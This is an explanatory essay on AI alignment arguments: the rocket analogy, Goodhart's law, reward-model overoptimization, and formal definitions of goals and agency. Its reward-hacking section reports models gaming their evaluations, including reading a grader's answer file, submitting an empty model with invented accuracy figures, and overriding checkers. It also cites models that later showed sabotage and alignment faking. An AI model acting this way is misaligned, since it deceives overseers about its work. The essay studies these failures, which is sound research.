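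A critic of the dialogue thought that engineers could manage without a full theory. After a few spaceplanes had reached orbit and missed the Moon, mathematicians could fit a curve relating the Moon's position to the direction of thrust. The physics partly supports this. From a low orbit in the same plane as the Moon's, a pilot who fires the engine two or three minutes before the Moon rises, and stops at the right speed, will get close to the Moon on the five-day path. With enough rockets, engineers could find such a rule by trial and error. Yudkowsky's defender replied that basic research doesn't work like this. Soares had allowed that a stubborn civilization might reach space through years of trial and error, but he thought reaching a particular place would still be a separate problem. Their case is strongest if each failed attempt has severe consequences, which for AI is the worry in premise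 1.

AI developers steer a system by retraining it when it misbehaves. Some critics add that AI is much more forgiving than rocketry, since a developer can usually double a model's size or training data without trouble, while a rocket with doubled fuel tanks would explode. A defender answered that this concerns how capable the system is, and that doubling a rocket's thrust during a manoeuvre would certainly make it miss. The reply is fair about rockets, but it doesn't show that an AI system's goals are as sensitive to error as a rocket's path. Critics can say that human feedback has made language models behave better than many expected, and defenders can respond that this has happened only in conditions where correction by retraining still works.

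### Knowing where the Moon is

The comparison makes alignment look too easy in one respect, because everyone in the dialogue can see the Moon, while nobody has a full description of what people value. Soares sets aside the choice of what to aim for as "target selection" and leaves most of it to moral philosophers, psychologists and others.

Soares's test for alignment research sets aside the difficulty about values. Suppose people had an extremely powerful computer with access to the internet, an automated factory and plenty of money. If they could program it to reliably pursue a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, he thinks a large share of alignment research would be complete. Such a machine would be dangerous, and Soares isn't proposing that anyone build one. He compares the test to asking whether one could hit the Moon if fuel and winds were no concern.

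In the comments on the essay, a critic pointed out that people already program computers to pursue goals that take no account of human welfare. Google Maps looks for the shortest route, and it won't hack into construction equipment to build a bridge that would shorten it. But Google Maps works by fixed methods inside a fixed map, while Soares's diamond computer would have to find its own methods in the real world and still keep to its goal. A defender added that an AI system that reliably pursues a known but harmful goal accounts for only a small minority of the disasters that worry MIRI. He expected that, more often, developers wouldn't know how the system's goals were encoded, wouldn't notice that it had any, or would find that it had stopped being safe after it or its surroundings changed.

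Another difference weakens the case for MIRI's research in particular. Once engineers understand how objects move in space, they have nearly everything they need to aim a rocket, because they already control the direction and duration of its thrust. But people could have a theory of how ideal agents make decisions and still not know which of a network's billions of parameters to change, or how, to give it a particular goal. Defenders can say that a good theory of agency would cover how a physical system comes to have goals, which would help people work out what to change. That is more than Beth asks for, though, and it isn't obvious that results about simplified agents would lead to such a theory.

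### Fuel, materials and theory

*An extended rocket alignment analogy*, a forum post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, lists much of what people needed besides Newton's laws to reach the Moon. They had to find fuels powerful enough to lift a rocket and stable enough not to explode on the launch pad. Chemists tried one ingredient, tetranitromethane, that tended to explode and blow off people's fingers. Spacecraft parts had to withstand temperatures from about −155 °C to 1,650 °C, and some required materials that nobody had made before. Engineers also needed radio links to know what their rockets were doing.

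The post then asks what people could usefully have done at earlier dates. In 1800 they might have guessed that better chemistry, materials and understanding of orbits would all help. It would have been a mistake to scold chemists for freezing gases instead of working on the Moon, or to stop the astronomers. In 1400 nobody could have made a sensible plan, because systematic science did not yet exist. The post concludes that theoretical work on alignment and engineering work on neural networks are both reasonable.

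Beth would accept most of this. She is glad that others work on aerodynamics, and she expects engineers to design the rocket. She puts the aiming problem first because she thinks it will take the most time. Soares adds that safety engineering is part of building anything that works, so companies will do much of it anyway, while few people were working on alignment when he wrote. Both are reasons for some people to study theory, but they don't show that theory is the only thing missing, or which theory to study. Soares acknowledges the second point. Someone without the ideas of calculus and gravitation might spend a career on aether, the substance that physicists once thought filled space, with no way to tell in advance that it was the wrong choice.

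A commenter on his essay compared MIRI to tenth-century Chinese philosophers trying to make the Saturn V safe using what they know about fire arrows. The reply was that MIRI's work is more like Chinese mathematicians studying calculus and gravity, which is hard but far easier than designing safety features for a rocket that doesn't exist. This is a good reply to the charge that the work is premature. But mathematicians who started on calculus in the tenth century might have needed several hundred years, so premise 5, that the conceptual work can succeed in time, still needs its own evidence.

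### Rockets that miss

If Alfonso's spaceplane misses the Moon, he can build another. Beth never argues that a first failure would prevent further attempts, so a reader can agree with her about orbits and still think that launching things into space is the quickest way to learn about it.

Zvi (2023), in *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2*, returned to the comparison after a SpaceX rocket blew up before reaching orbit. As far as Zvi knew, nobody was hurt, and the company could try again after repairing the launch pad. Developers who lost control of a sufficiently powerful AI system would not be able to repair the damage and try again.

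One reader replied, in the comments on *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2*, that the explosion is weak evidence about whether the same engineers could succeed the first time if they had to. They use trial and error on real rockets because it is cheap. The reader thought that someone who runs an AI company should expect a more careful route to require either giving up part of a technical lead or working under regulation that rules out the fastest method. The reader suspected that Yudkowsky is pessimistic mainly because he thinks alignment is much harder than launching and landing a rocket on the first attempt. If so, rockets can illustrate his view, but he needs other reasons for thinking alignment is that hard.

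Yudkowsky's defender did not regard the missing argument as a flaw, since the dialogue was about how well people understand alignment, not how bad a failure would be. But the case for doing theory before experiments depends on both, because confused people can reasonably experiment when failures do little harm.

### Isaac and the fluxions

A forum post from June 2026 accepts the rocket as a picture of a project that must work the first time, but rejects it as an explanation of why anyone would do agent foundations, because rocket science gives theorists no reason to avoid experiments. The post imagines England in 1666 with an asteroid on the way. Some scholars study cannonballs and falling stones, while a man called Isaac looks for a general theory of throwing things. They have no real disagreement, because more measurements of cannonballs can only help Isaac. Infinitely many laws of motion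 are mathematically possible, and he can find out which ones hold only by watching how objects move.

In the second story, Isaac is thinking about something he calls "fluxions". He can't define them and can only point to examples, such as hot coffee cooling faster than lukewarm coffee, or a pendulum swinging. He believes that some fluxions will be very dangerous to England. Meanwhile, others have built a profitable trade in things that behave like coffee and pendulums, and researchers have begun to study those products closely. Isaac won't join them. He suspects that economies and beliefs are fluxions too, and that coffee may be a small and peculiar case whose details won't carry over to the rest. He would happily study each kind as it came along if he had more time, but he thinks the danger is close, so he bets on a general theory, although he expects to make no progress.

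The coffee stands for today's neural networks, and Isaac for a researcher in agent foundations. Unlike Isaac, the reader knows that coffee and pendulums have a common theory. Newton called a rate of change a "fluxion", and equations that relate a quantity to its rate of change are now called differential equations. Coffee at 90 °C in a room at 20 °C cools about seven times as fast as coffee at 30 °C, because the rate is proportional to the difference from the room's temperature. The pendulum also follows a differential equation.

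The post concedes that Isaac might not be as lucky as Beth. His vague idea might point to differential equations, to something real that has no general theory, or to nothing at all. Whichever it is, his fear of the danger might be right or wrong. This puts him in a much weaker position than Beth. Her research looks wise because readers know that calculus exists to be found, while his is a gamble with unknown odds. *Agent foundations*, an essay by a researcher in the field, says that people there are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones to study, and that it is hard even to see how experiments would be relevant.

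The post also claims that, whichever of these possibilities is true, it makes no sense to ask Isaac to base his theory more on coffee. That goes too far, because if fluxions are differential equations, a theory that got the cooling of coffee wrong would be a bad theory, and a cheap thermometer could show it. Isaac's better argument is that he is short of time and that facts about coffee may not carry over to the dangerous cases. This is a reason to spend fewer hours on coffee, but not to ignore measurements that others have already made.

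Even if Isaac succeeds completely, he might get less than he hopes for. Newton's laws give the exact equations for a rocket moving under the pull of both the Earth and the Moon, but those equations have no general solution that engineers can write down and use. Engineers find the path by computer, adding up a very large number of tiny steps. Alfonso was right that calculating machines would be good at that, but without Newton, engineers would not have known which steps the machines should add.

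## Why rough concepts are said to fail under strong optimization

The rocket comparison depends on the assumption that aiming an AI system requires something like Newton's laws, so premise 2 still needs its own argument. Wentworth tries to give one in *Why Agent Foundations?*. He starts from what he calls the obvious stupid idea, which is to have people label plans, actions or outcomes as good or bad and then train an AI system to pursue whatever earns the good labels. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one version of this.

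Even if developers could do this cheaply on a large scale, Wentworth sees two ways it could go wrong. Training could favour whatever looks good to fallible human raters. Even with perfect labels, the system might learn a goal that matches them only in situations like those in training, much as evolution selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception.

Under ordinary optimization, neither failure is a disaster. What looks good to people usually is good, and a system with a slightly wrong goal behaves well most of the time. Wentworth thinks the trouble starts when a system optimizes hard for a goal that differs from what people want, which is where Goodhart's law applies. In a story he tells, Soviet planners rewarded a nail factory for the number of nails it made, and it produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they switched to rewarding total weight, it produced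 heavy lumps of steel.

The firm with the travel assistant could have the same problem. If it scores the assistant by a customer survey, a weak assistant can raise its score only by finding better trips, but a stronger one might learn to send the survey before the customer has seen the hotel. Wentworth's extreme case is a world that an AI system has arranged to look wonderful to the people who provide the labels, though it is all facade and perhaps nobody lives there.

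### The radio leak and True Names

Wentworth disagrees with the common conclusion that every measure is imperfect and Goodhart's law is unavoidable. His counterexample is a secure electronic device that leaks a faint radio signal. Its designers make sure that the radio signal has zero correlation with the device's internal signals, but a clever adversary still recovers some of the secret using more complicated statistics.

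For example, let X be the secret, which is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the radio leak Y, the square of X. Correlation measures whether Y tends to rise or fall as X rises. Here it is exactly zero, because X and X times Y both average zero. But an adversary who hears Y learns whether X is 0, which raises their chance of guessing the secret from one in three to two in three.

Mutual information is a different measure, which adds up how much more often each pair of values occurs than it would if X and Y had nothing to do with each other:

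$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Three pairs can occur, each with probability 1/3. For X = 0 and Y = 0, the fraction is (1/3) ÷ (1/9) = 3. For the other two pairs it is (1/3) ÷ (2/9) = 1.5. The sum is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\log_2 3 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_2 1.5 \approx 0.53 + 0.39 = 0.92 \text{ bits}$$

The whole secret contains log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58, so the leak reveals more than half of it. If the mutual information were zero, every value of X would be as likely after the adversary heard the radio as before, so no statistical method could help the adversary, even with unlimited computing power.

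Zero correlation was a proxy for "no leak", and it failed under optimization. Zero mutual information does not fail in this way, which is why Wentworth calls it a True Name. People can still apply a True Name to the wrong thing. In this case, the guarantee covers the radio signal but not the device's power consumption, and it holds only if the real device matches the engineers' description of it.

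For the labelling scheme, Wentworth would like a True Name for human values, for something that points to them, or for a substitute such as "do what I mean". For the other failure, he wants True Names for optimizers and goals, so that people could examine a trained system to see whether it had acquired the wrong goal. Looking for these soon requires an account of simpler concepts too, such as world models and abstraction.

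Wentworth expects a good formulation of a concept to appear in many different instances of it, and he wants proofs and experiments showing that systems satisfying it also have the other properties people expect. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, he illustrates a wrong definition with modularity, or how far a neural network divides into separate parts, which researchers measure with a formula he calls hacky. Theorems about the wrong notion of modularity, he says, would have to assume a great deal and would prove little. He also thinks related concepts have to be worked out together. Newton could tell that he had the right notions of force, mass and acceleration because a simple equation connected them.

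So far the argument rests on a story about nails and an example about radios. These show that some proxies fail under strong optimization and that at least one formulation doesn't. How badly and how soon the proxies in AI training fail has to be measured.

### Reward models under pressure

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of what happens when a language model is optimized against an imperfect reward model. Companies that train on human feedback usually fit a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then optimize a language model against its scores. Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy models on those labels, optimized a language model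 against each proxy, and measured how the gold score changed.

The gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy went on reporting improvement. One way to optimize is "best-of-n", in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. For this method the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would write, and α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at d = α/β, beyond which the optimized model does worse than the original. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

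The fall in true quality matters more to Wentworth's argument than the levelling off. Suppose a proxy's score is true quality plus random error, both normally distributed with equal variance. Then only about half of any gain in the score is a gain in true quality, but more optimization always helps a little. Gao and colleagues therefore think most of the decline happens because the proxy has learned patterns that hold among ordinary answers but not beyond them. For example, if the proxy has learned that longer answers are better, optimization pushes the model to write answers so long that this is no longer true.

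Some of their results are less alarming. Bigger proxies and more labels both reduced the damage. A language model with five times as many parameters overoptimized no more than a smaller one, although they compared only two sizes. However, none of these models was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating to models that are. Their experiment also does not test Wentworth's worry about raters, because the gold model's judgement was correct by definition.

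Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much pressure a proxy can bear for a given amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula for the best achievable gain is

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. It fitted their experiments closely, explaining 97 to 99 percent of the variation. The practical advice is to let K grow in step with log M. A smaller K wastes what the data could teach, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

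Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the gain slowly. Once the amount of data is the limit, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, so a developer with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion. That is far beyond anything Aouad and colleagues tested, and their theoretical model assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others. But the formula gives some support to the idea that a learned proxy has a limited capacity that people can estimate without a theory of agency.

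### Reward hacking in trained models

Reward models are one kind of proxy. Developers also train models on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, and a model can learn to pass the check without doing the intended task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek multi-step tasks that they could complete honestly or through shortcuts. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log file for certain entries, which takes about eight steps. Instead, it found a file meant for the grader, which the instructions never mentioned, and copied the answers in two steps. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small machine-learning model. It read the script that would check its submission, saw that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file along with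 invented accuracy figures.

The share of runs with such exploits ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but had much less later reinforcement learning, cheated in 0.6 percent of runs. This suggests that optimizing hard against a score teaches models to exploit it, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts the comparison as suggestive for one family of models, but declines to pool rates from different studies or to infer that larger models cheat more.

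Thaman's other results are mixed. Simple changes, such as blocking the model's access to the grader's files, cut exploits by 87.7 percent without reducing the number of tasks completed. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suspects that their training suppresses cheating only while they can manage the task honestly. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

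Cheating learned in one task can also spread to others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained models in a setting where they could override the program that checked their answers, then gave them ordinary coding problems from a different test. Between 5 and 40 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests now looked like exploits, with the models writing the expected outputs straight into their code instead of overriding the checker. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe a more worrying result from Anthropic, in which models that learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. According to Thaman's summary, this included sabotage and pretending to be aligned, and some countermeasures reduced it.

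These experiments are strong evidence that Goodhart's law applies to AI systems as well as to Soviet planning. They are weaker evidence for premise 2 as a whole, because the researchers found the exploits by reading logs and running hidden checks, and fixed many of them by closing loopholes, without needing a True Name. The argument also depends on the claim that, at some level of capability, people will stop noticing the exploits or run out of time to fix them.

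### Whether limited optimization is enough

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to prove something close to that further claim. They note that most known reward hacking is harmless and that developers can usually patch a particular flaw, but they worry that there are too many possible flaws to list in advance. They consider an agent that knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed score based only on outcomes. They prove that this agent will do worse than a chosen safety threshold unless the score contains a minimum amount of information about what people want.

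In their simplest example, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the agent can reach only some outcomes. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen outcome is safe, s the chance of safety that people want, and a the chance that any given outcome is within reach. The score then needs at least

$$\frac{1}{a}\left[\,s\log_2\frac{s}{q} + (1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-q}\,\right] \text{ bits}$$

If one outcome in a thousand is safe, people want 90 percent safety, and one outcome in a million is within reach, the bracketed term is 8.5 and the total is 8.5 million bits. A yes-or-no comparison gives at most one bit, so 100,000 comparisons would be far too few. But 8.5 million bits is about a megabyte, roughly the text of a long novel, and a model trained on much of the internet may already have learned more than that about human preferences.

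So the conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. Marklund and colleagues think realistic numbers are far larger, since an outcome for a coding agent is a long record of future events that might take terabytes to describe. Their basic theorem also assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good gives the agent no information about any other. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that this changes the result little if the outcomes in a group are about equally easy to reach. That condition seems strict, because people often care about broad features of an outcome, such as whether anyone got hurt, which a capable agent could achieve in many ways.

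In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues make an argument for the other side. They prove that, under a mild condition, even a small amount of information about people's preferences allows some score that does better than no optimization, as long as the agent pursues it only weakly. They call this Goldilocks' Law, and the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curve fits it. Developers already apply this principle when they penalize a model for drifting far from its starting point or stop training early.

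Stopping early gives up some of the benefits of a more capable system, which the companies building these systems want. It also requires a good way to measure optimization pressure. KL divergence measures how far training has moved a model's answers, but Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. A model can stay close to its starting point and still optimize hard when it acts as an agent with money and internet access. Anyone who relies on limited optimization therefore needs a way to tell how hard a system is optimizing, a concept that agent foundations researchers are trying to define.

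### Turner on values and evaluations

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks Goodhart's law threatens only some kinds of agent. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about whatever she would rate as hard work. At first the boy would behave the same in either case. But as a boy who cares about her ratings gets cleverer, he looks for flaws in her judgement. For example, she rates plans that keep him near the gym a little higher because she has a crush on the gym teacher. Eventually he searches for an argument that would make her approve of anything. A boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such an argument, because finding it wouldn't get any work done.

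On this view, an agent's values guide its search, and the search isn't adversarial to them. Turner argues that an agent able to think about its own thinking would avoid ideas that might trick it. An agent that wants diamonds can foresee that fooling itself about diamonds would leave it with fewer of them. An agent's values don't have to be exact either. One student may care slightly more about grades and another about learning, but both will do well at school. Turner doubts that a human brain contains any True Name of its owner's values that one could safely maximize, though people still want things.

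This is a serious objection to the picture of an AI system that relentlessly exploits errors in its own standard, but it doesn't remove the pressure that training applies. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, no model was trying to fool the proxy, yet selection still favored outputs that exploited its flaws. Turner's argument concerns what the finished agent wants, and developers would still have to train an agent to want the right things. He accepts that a superintelligent agent that cared about the wrong things would kill everyone. His critics replied that imperfection is dangerous in either design, because an agent that cares about ratings manipulates the person who gives them, and an agent with slightly wrong values competes with people for resources. It is an open question how wrong the values can be before that happens, and Turner's examples about school and sweets can't settle it for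 a system much more powerful than people.

### Pope on evolution

Quintin Pope criticizes the example behind the other failure Wentworth describes. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope disputes the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did after evolution had built human brains. He makes a similar complaint about using contraception and ice cream to predict what AI systems will want.

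Evolution changes genes, and genes set up a brain that then learns from its surroundings. Pope compares the genome to the code that runs a training process, and the connections in a brain to a network's parameters. Evolution never adjusts those connections directly, and each generation has to learn its skills and values again. A person today who uses contraception is therefore more like a fresh copy of an AI system, trained from the start on different data, than like a system that behaved well in training and then met something new. Pope thinks two systems trained on different data will usually differ more than one system does when it moves between two settings, so the analogy with evolution makes AI look less predictable than it is.

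He adds that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them care about it, whereas a language model reads a great deal about human values while developers are shaping its behaviour. He says people come to want more ice cream because eating it triggers reward, and concludes that developers should avoid rewarding bad behaviour. He admits that this isn't easy when the reward comes from a learned model whose details nobody knows.

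A critic answered that if a difference in mechanism were enough to rule out a comparison, almost no argument from past cases would survive. That is fair in general, but the difference Pope points out bears directly on what people want to infer, and contraception looks like weak evidence about how a trained network will generalize. Wentworth's argument doesn't need it. The models in *Countdown-Code* carried cheating from one setting to another, which is a small, direct example of a trained system doing something its developers didn't want. It also fits Pope's diagnosis, because the training had rewarded the cheating.

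### Nails and one-time pads

Wentworth himself raises the objection that people often succeed without the mathematics. Factories now make good nails, although every manufacturer would like to cut corners, because competition and reputation solved the problem long before anyone had a rigorous theory of markets. Similarly, people could see that the one-time pad, which encrypts a message by combining it with a random key of the same length, was secure long before anyone proved it. Developers might likewise stumble on a method that aligns AI systems.

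Wentworth accepts that they might, but replies that they might also fail by accident. Without the True Name, people would not know which had happened until it was too late, because both of his examples of failure look fine at first glance. People have ruined markets and codes many times, often with disastrous results, since it is rarely obvious which parts of a working method are essential. For instance, a sender who is short of keys for a one-time pad may be tempted to use one twice. An eavesdropper can then subtract one encrypted message from the other, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two texts. That is often enough to work out both.

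The code example supports this reply better than the nail example. A carpenter who buys a bad nail finds out when it bends, so buyers could recognize good nails without any theory. The users of a broken code see nothing wrong, because their messages look as scrambled as before, and they may learn of the break only from what their enemies do. The reply is strong if a misaligned AI system would resemble the broken code, behaving well while its developers could still correct it. Wentworth also believes that accidental success is unlikely, because people have failed to solve similar problems by default, but he left that argument for another essay.

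## Whether goals, agency and optimization can be defined exactly

Wentworth's radio engineers could replace a bad measure of leakage with a good one because Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already given the vague word "information" an exact meaning, measured in bits. According to Premise 3, nobody has done the same for goals, agency and optimization. Several researchers have tried, and some of their definitions are exact enough to calculate with. If the definitions capture the same thing, they should agree about awkward cases such as a thermostat, a ball that settles at the bottom of a bowl, a lookup table that stores a good chess move for every position, a market, and evolution.

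### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) needs a ranking of outcomes from best to worst and a way of counting them. The score of an outcome x is

$$\text{OP}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as } x}$$

Suppose someone divides the bowl into 1,024 equal patches and ranks lower patches above higher ones. A ball at rest in the lowest patch is in the best of 1,024 states, so it scores 10 bits. If the person instead ranks higher patches above lower ones, every patch is at least as good as the lowest one, so the same ball scores 0 bits.

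Counting outcomes works only if they would all be equally likely without optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore replaces the fraction with the probability that an outcome at least as good would occur without optimization. Ten coins that all show heads score 10 bits if the coins are fair, but only 1.5 bits if each coin lands heads nine times out of ten. Two observers who disagree about what would have happened anyway will give different scores.

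Demski points out that this default can be hard to construct. Suppose a friend drives a visitor to the airport in a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can predict that they will arrive, but not which turns the friend will take. To measure how well the friend steers, the visitor has to imagine a friend who turns at random, while keeping every other belief about the city. The visitor therefore has to pick out the agent first and then forget about it. Demski concludes that the measure works better for checking a known agent than for finding one.

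Yudkowsky doesn't think that a high score alone makes something an optimizer. Describing it as having goals must also shorten the total description of what happens, and there must be no better description that leaves goals out. A coin that always comes up heads can be described without saying that it wants to. The ball scores 10 bits but isn't an optimizer either, because gravity is enough to predict where it will stop. He accepts that this test depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a person from the moving parts of the brain, without using the person's goals.

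### Convergence on a target

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from any of a large set of starting states (the basin) to a small set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way. This definition doesn't require a ranking of outcomes or a separate agent.

His first example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with the estimate x = 1 and repeatedly changes it by a small step to lower (x² − 2)². Flint says the program will still arrive at 1.414 if someone overwrites the estimate while it is running. This is slightly overstated, since an estimate of −1 leads to −1.414, and with his step size an estimate of 100 makes the program overshoot by more each time. But he also says every basin has an edge, and a precise definition lets people find it.

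Billiard balls fail the test because moving one of them changes where they all stop. A bottle cap also fails, though it keeps water in a small region, because water that gets out doesn't go back in. The computer scientist Daniel Filan had used the bottle cap as a counterexample to other definitions. He also asked whether a man's liver is optimizing his income, since he couldn't earn money without it. Flint thinks this question has no answer, because the man and the economy together are an optimizing system, and such a system can't always be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized.

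The ball in the bowl counts as an optimizing system, though only a weak one. It rolls back to the bottom after a push, but a barrier can stop it, whereas a robot whose goal was to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. Flint also distinguishes systems by how easily someone can give them a new target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot push the ball uphill, but no such small change would make the ball roll uphill by itself. A chess lookup table, together with its board, tends to reach winning positions from many starting points. But making the table play to lose would mean rewriting most of its entries, while most chess programs would need only a small change.

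The definition leaves open how small the target set has to be. If it only has to be one state smaller than the basin, almost any system that settles down would qualify.

### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that people can explain a system in different ways. From the physical stance, they predict its behavior from the laws of physics and its physical makeup. From the intentional stance, they treat it as if it had beliefs and desires and predict that it will act sensibly given them. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarizes his view as roughly that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is an agent, only a question of how well that description fits.

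Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. A "device" is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is something that pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. An observer starts with a half-and-half guess between the two and updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Here M_g is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agents under consideration, and M_d is the same average for devices. In the test world, a triangle moves around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. Each agent's goal is one of the balloons. Each device chooses its next move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it.

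Suppose the triangle takes ten steps straight up a corridor towards a distant red balloon. The agent model has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the right balloon. Averaged over all possible error rates, an agent has a 1 in 11 chance of making ten correct moves in a row, so the agent model gives the ten steps a probability of about 1/44. The device model has to learn which of four possible moves follows a move up into open space, and it gives the same steps a probability of 1/286. If the two models start out equally likely, the triangle is an agent with probability 87 percent.

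If the balloon is far away on a diagonal and the triangle zigzags towards it, alternating between up and right, the triangle gets closer just as quickly. But two moves are now equally good at every step, and the agent model can't predict which one the triangle will choose, so M_g falls to 1/45,056. Two simple device rules predict the zigzag, and M_d is 1/3,136. The probability that the triangle is an agent drops to about 7 percent. This probability depends on which other explanations the observer has available, as well as on how well the triangle approaches the balloon.

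Choosing those explanations takes some judgement. Orseau and colleagues consider letting devices be any computer program, with shorter programs more probable. A device could then contain a whole planning program, so the device explanation would never be much less probable than the agent explanation. If the observer also penalizes slow programs, almost everything can look like an agent, because the time the agent model spends planning isn't penalized. They suggest correcting this by lowering the prior probability of agents.

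They class a falling stone as a device, because Newton's laws predict its curved path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short. The part of AlphaGo that picks a move without looking ahead is purely reactive, yet they say it strongly invites the intentional stance, because its mechanical description is a huge list of numbers while "it wants to win" is short. The same reasoning makes the chess table an agent.

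### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (2022) uses experiments, rather than the length of descriptions, to identify agents. It treats an agent as something that would act differently if its actions had different effects. The method uses a causal graph with one layer for ordinary variables, such as where a mouse goes and whether it gets cheese, and another for the rule that governs each variable. The researcher changes the rules one at a time and records which other rules respond. If the mouse's way of moving changes when the cheese is somewhere else, its movement is a decision. One algorithm turns the experimental data into a graph, a second identifies the decisions and goals in it, and a third works backwards from the goals to the graph. The paper proves the algorithms correct under its assumptions.

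The chess table gets a very different result on this test. It isn't an agent, because it would keep playing for checkmate even if the rules changed so that checkmate lost the game. A thermostat isn't one either, because it would keep calling for heat after someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Evolution passes the test, because when snow stops falling and white fur no longer hides hares, later generations will tend to be brown.

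The result depends on where the researcher draws the system's boundary. A firm that builds thermostats would notice the rewired heater and change the thermostat's design, so the thermostat and the firm together do adapt. The same is true of the chess table and whoever calculated its moves.

### Goal-directedness as prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to Dennett's idea that a goal is worth mentioning if it helps to predict behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), gives a degree instead of a yes or no. For each level of success at a goal, they find the behaviour that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. They then compare the best of these models with blind guessing. For a single decision with n options,

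$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\pi^*}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi^*(D) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where π*(D) is the probability that the model gives to the decision actually made, and the logarithm is the natural one.

In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best model predicts "towards the cheese" with probability 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A blind guess gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.19, because the same goal predicts its behavior equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

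Multiplying a goal's values by ten or adding a constant to them doesn't change a system's MEG score, and a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. The maximum score rises with the number of options. A chess lookup table that always picks the single best move out of 30 scores ln 30, or about 3.4, for each position.

But MEG measures only how much better a goal predicts behavior than random guessing does, not whether it predicts better than physics. If the side of the bowl where the ball starts is treated as its observation and the direction it rolls as its decision, the ball scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that never misses the cheese. So before using the formula, someone has to decide that a ball's rolling isn't a decision, and also which goals count. When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a whole class of possible goals for the one that predicts best. If that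 class includes goals like "make exactly these movements", every perfectly predictable system gets the maximum score.

### Where the verdicts conflict

The original works discuss only some of these cases, and the other verdicts come from applying their definitions.

| Case | Optimization power | Robust convergence | Agent or device | Causal intervention | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
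| Thermostat | A few bits | Yes, with its room and heater | On a knife edge | No, unless its designer is included | High |
| Ball in a bowl | 10 bits, but gravity explains them | Yes, weakly | Device | No | High, if rolling counts as a decision |
| Chess lookup table | Many bits | Yes, with its board | Agent | No, unless its author is included | High |
| Market | Needs a ranking that the market may not have | Yes, if prices settle again after a shock | Depends on the rival models | Yes, because traders adapt | Depends on the goal chosen |
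| Evolution | Many bits, if fitness is the ranking | Yes, in a stable environment | Depends on the rival models | Yes, over generations | Depends on the variables chosen |

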